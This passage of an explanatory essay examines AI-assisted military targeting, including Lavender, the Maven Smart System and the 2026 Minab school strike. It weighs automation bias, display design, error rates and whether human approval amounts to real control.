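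Those numbers show why operators need to know the prior. If the software detected all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. An alarm for a type of missile that the enemy did not have would always be wrong, however closely the object's speed and direction matched that type.

It is not clear that the Tornado case was an example of automation bias. The crew accepted a wrong label, but they had little information about its quality, so they may not have trusted it too much. More sceptical operators with the same display and radio link, and one minute to decide, might also have fired.

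### Lavender and the choice of a threshold

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that Israel's Lavender system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, described a list of up to 37,000 suspected militants. They said that a check of a sample found about 10% to be wrong, and that reviews took about 20 seconds and mainly confirmed that the target was a man. No published official inquiry has examined the system.

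The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, consider it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They attribute what happened to the confidence levels that human commanders accepted.

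Both sides agree that Israeli forces used a system called Lavender to help process intelligence about suspected militants. They disagree about whether it in effect chose targets, how closely people checked them, and how often it was wrong. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, though being on the list did not necessarily mean being attacked. Nobody outside the Israeli military can check either number.

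The dispute over confidence levels affects what a display should show. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90 and 5% of them are not militants, while another 1,000 score between 80 and 90 and 20% are not. If a commander lowers the threshold from 90 to 80, the list doubles, but the number of wrong names rises from 50 to 250. An officer who sees only a name cannot tell that the new names are four times as likely to be wrong. The display would have to show the score, the threshold and how often people with that score proved to be militants beside each name.

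### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System (Maven) is the main American platform for fusing intelligence and planning strikes. The government owns it and the company Palantir develops it, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Maven combines sources including intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It cites a count of 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, and notes that the number has since grown.

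In May 2024 the Pentagon was preparing to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands and on the Joint Staff (Defense News, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every combatant command was using it by April 2026. In October 2026 a new licence opened it to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves. NATO's own version took a year to gain full security approval, according to CSET's *Coalition Operations*. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, a projection based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

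The evidence about Maven's role in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, comes from people with different interests. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the main official statement, made by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command.

| Claim | Who makes it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, and humans make the final decisions | Cooper | Official statement that does not name Maven |
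| The tools include Maven and a large language model | Manson | Journalist's reporting |
| US forces used Maven to identify and bomb over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours | Defense Department officials, according to Terrill | Official claim reported by a journalist |
| Maven helped US forces strike ten times as many targets in the first day as was possible before it | CSIS | Outside analysis |
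| Language models have made targeting five times faster | An anonymous official in Manson's book | Single unnamed source |

These claims are all about speed or volume, not how many of the targets were correct. Manson adds that the first day's 1,000 strikes were not necessarily the result of AI.

### What Maven's users see

CSIS describes an interface in which computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around potential targets in live drone or satellite video. People can check the labels. A user who selects a target sees which aircraft or other weapons could strike it and can compare them by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same system.

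CSIS's description doesn't mention a confidence score beside the yellow box, a list of sources, the age of the information or a reason for the label. Maven may still have them, because public demonstrations of military software leave a lot out. But the published material describes more support for choosing a weapon than for deciding whether the target is real. A user can easily check that one aircraft is closer than another, but CSIS describes no comparable way to check that the object in the box is a launcher.

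Information about accuracy would matter a lot here. In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% when it was snowing. The models have presumably improved since then, but if the box marking a detection looked the same in sunshine and in snow, the user would still have to remember that the accuracy differed.

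Merging systems can also remove clues about provenance. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven in September 2026 with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems. CSIS quotes the project's founding director, Drew Cukor, recalling that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A single map is a great improvement on that, but analysts who collected an image from one terminal and a report from another at least knew where each had come from. On a single map, they know this only if the software records each item's source and shows it.

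Changing how people report can have a similar effect. Since July 2026, Marine units have had to enter structured data in a Maven application instead of writing narrative reports, according to *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026). Software can sort structured data by age or source far more easily than it can sort prose, but a warning such as "the driver who told us this has been wrong before" will reach a commander only if the form has a place for it.

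According to CSIS, former Maven technology chief Sean Batir told Manson that Maven's language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections. This raises a different concern, because users would struggle to check a fluent account of intent against sensor data.

### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, while Iranian state media report 182. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official cited by Michigan Public (2026). In October the Pentagon still had not published its full investigation, and senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times'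 *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

Their accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as one. Satellite images showed that the school had a playground and that walls and separate entrances had since divided it from the compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The article also notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

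The dispute is over whether software should have caught the mistake. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials familiar with the Pentagon's review. According to that investigation, some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

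CNN's sources, by contrast, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. That report does not say whether the platform was Maven. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in another system or reached different people.

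They suggest different remedies, though. If staff wrongly assumed that Maven was checking the age of the intelligence, the display should have shown which checks the software had and had not done. If staff dismissed warnings that did appear, another warning would probably have made little difference. If 400 of 1,000 targets carried an alert about old intelligence and each alert took five minutes to check, the checks would take about 33 hours of staff time, and a commander who wanted to strike all 1,000 targets within a day would be tempted to skip them. A rule against striking a target until somebody has cleared its alert would be harder to ignore, but it would slow the campaign.

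After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter whom Bloomberg quoted. The person said the functions had already found some anomalies, but did not say how many they had found or missed. The functions could have caught the Minab mistake only with access to recent images of the site or to the analyst's 2019 note.

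### Does approval demonstrate control?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), held in September, considered what such failures mean for the people who approve strikes. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that compressed decisions make it hard to determine afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

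Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested that lawmakers ask not only how autonomous a system is, but also whether it depends on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. Small changes in the input can greatly change what a statistical system recommends, and people may be unable to reconstruct why.

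The military case for speed is that an enemy launcher may fire or move while staff are still assembling the evidence, and that humans still decide. Cukor's figures strengthen this case. Suppose a target used to require 100 minutes of work, 97 for gathering data and 3 for analysis. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could handle ten times as many targets and analyse each one more carefully, for 10 minutes instead of 3.

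Commanders decide whether to use the saved time in that way. They could instead cut staff or order even more strikes, and accounts of Minab suggest that speed reduced the scrutiny a target received there. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. That comparison doesn't measure how many mistakes the 20 would catch.

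An approver who accepts every recommendation within seconds may be working with an excellent system or may not be checking at all. Approval is better evidence of control when people refuse wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Commanders could test this by occasionally inserting known mistakes in exercises and recording how long each approver takes and which evidence they open.

### What the rules require

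The main American and British rules and the main international declaration all call for human judgement or understanding, but most give little detail on what an operator's screen must show.

| Rule | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems (2023) | Weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with controls that trained operators can readily understand and feedback on the system's status | The confidence, sources and reasons behind an individual target |
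| US Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206 on analysis and sourcing | A description of the quality and credibility of sources, an explanation of uncertainty, and a clear distinction between information and assumptions | Whether labels on a targeting display count as analytic products |
| Britain's JSP 936 on dependable AI (2024) | Appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs by the people concerned | How much understanding is appropriate for each job |
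| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Training in what systems can and cannot do and in reducing automation bias, and data sources and methods that defence staff can audit | What an operator sees at the moment of decision; it is not legally binding |

Directive 3000.09 is the best known of these, but it covers weapons with autonomous functions. It does not clearly cover software that recommends a target to a person, who then orders a strike with an ordinary missile. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited new threats, lessons from Iran, and weapons such as autonomous mine-hunters and space-based interceptors. He did not mention what operators should be told about a recommended target. In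 September, Military Times still cited the 2023 version.

The intelligence standards come closest to what commanders ask for in interviews. Directive 203 lists factors that affect the quality of a source, including how old the information is, whether it is still current, possible deception, and the source's access, motivation and bias. An analyst's written report on the Minab site should therefore have dealt with the age of the evidence. But someone looking at a symbol on a map sees that qualification only if the software carries it over from the report. A rule that qualifiers must accompany the information from the report to the database and then to the display would close this gap.

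JSP 936 puts into practice five principles that Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires designers to build the means of understanding into a system. In the underlying policy, the ministry accepts that some machine learning cannot be fully explained, and asks instead that people be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy those accountable for it. This standard is realistic for a neural network, but an audit after the event does not help an operator who has ten seconds to make a decision.

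Almost 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. They also cite a provisional text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025, which calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. Both leave the measures to each state. Training may help, since the West Point cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice. But the Patriot crew could not have learned from training that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed.

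### What incidents cannot show

The Vincennes, Patriot and Minab cases are public because people died. Armed forces seldom publish cases in which an operator noticed a wrong label and rejected it, so the public record can't show how well operators catch errors. Suppose one system produces 100 wrong labels and its operators catch 97, while another produces three and its operators catch none. In both cases, three wrong labels lead to strikes, and perhaps to inquiries, so the public record looks the same.

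Before Flight 655 was shot down, the frigate USS Sides was nearby and also tracked the aircraft. Her captain judged that it was not a threat. Such judgments rarely become public, and this one did only because another ship's captain made the opposite one and investigators interviewed both crews.

Nobody can also rerun an incident with a better display to see whether the outcome would have changed. An arrow showing that Flight 655 was climbing might have stopped the captain of the Vincennes from firing, but he was in a gun battle and his crew were reporting a fighter, so he might have dismissed the arrow as a fault.

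The records needed for a fuller count are getting harder to keep. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, that staff working on the problem had left or moved to other jobs, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Klasing told the hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to mistaken attacks on civilians. Both houses of Congress are considering provisions to force the release of the Minab report. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but would not necessarily make it public.
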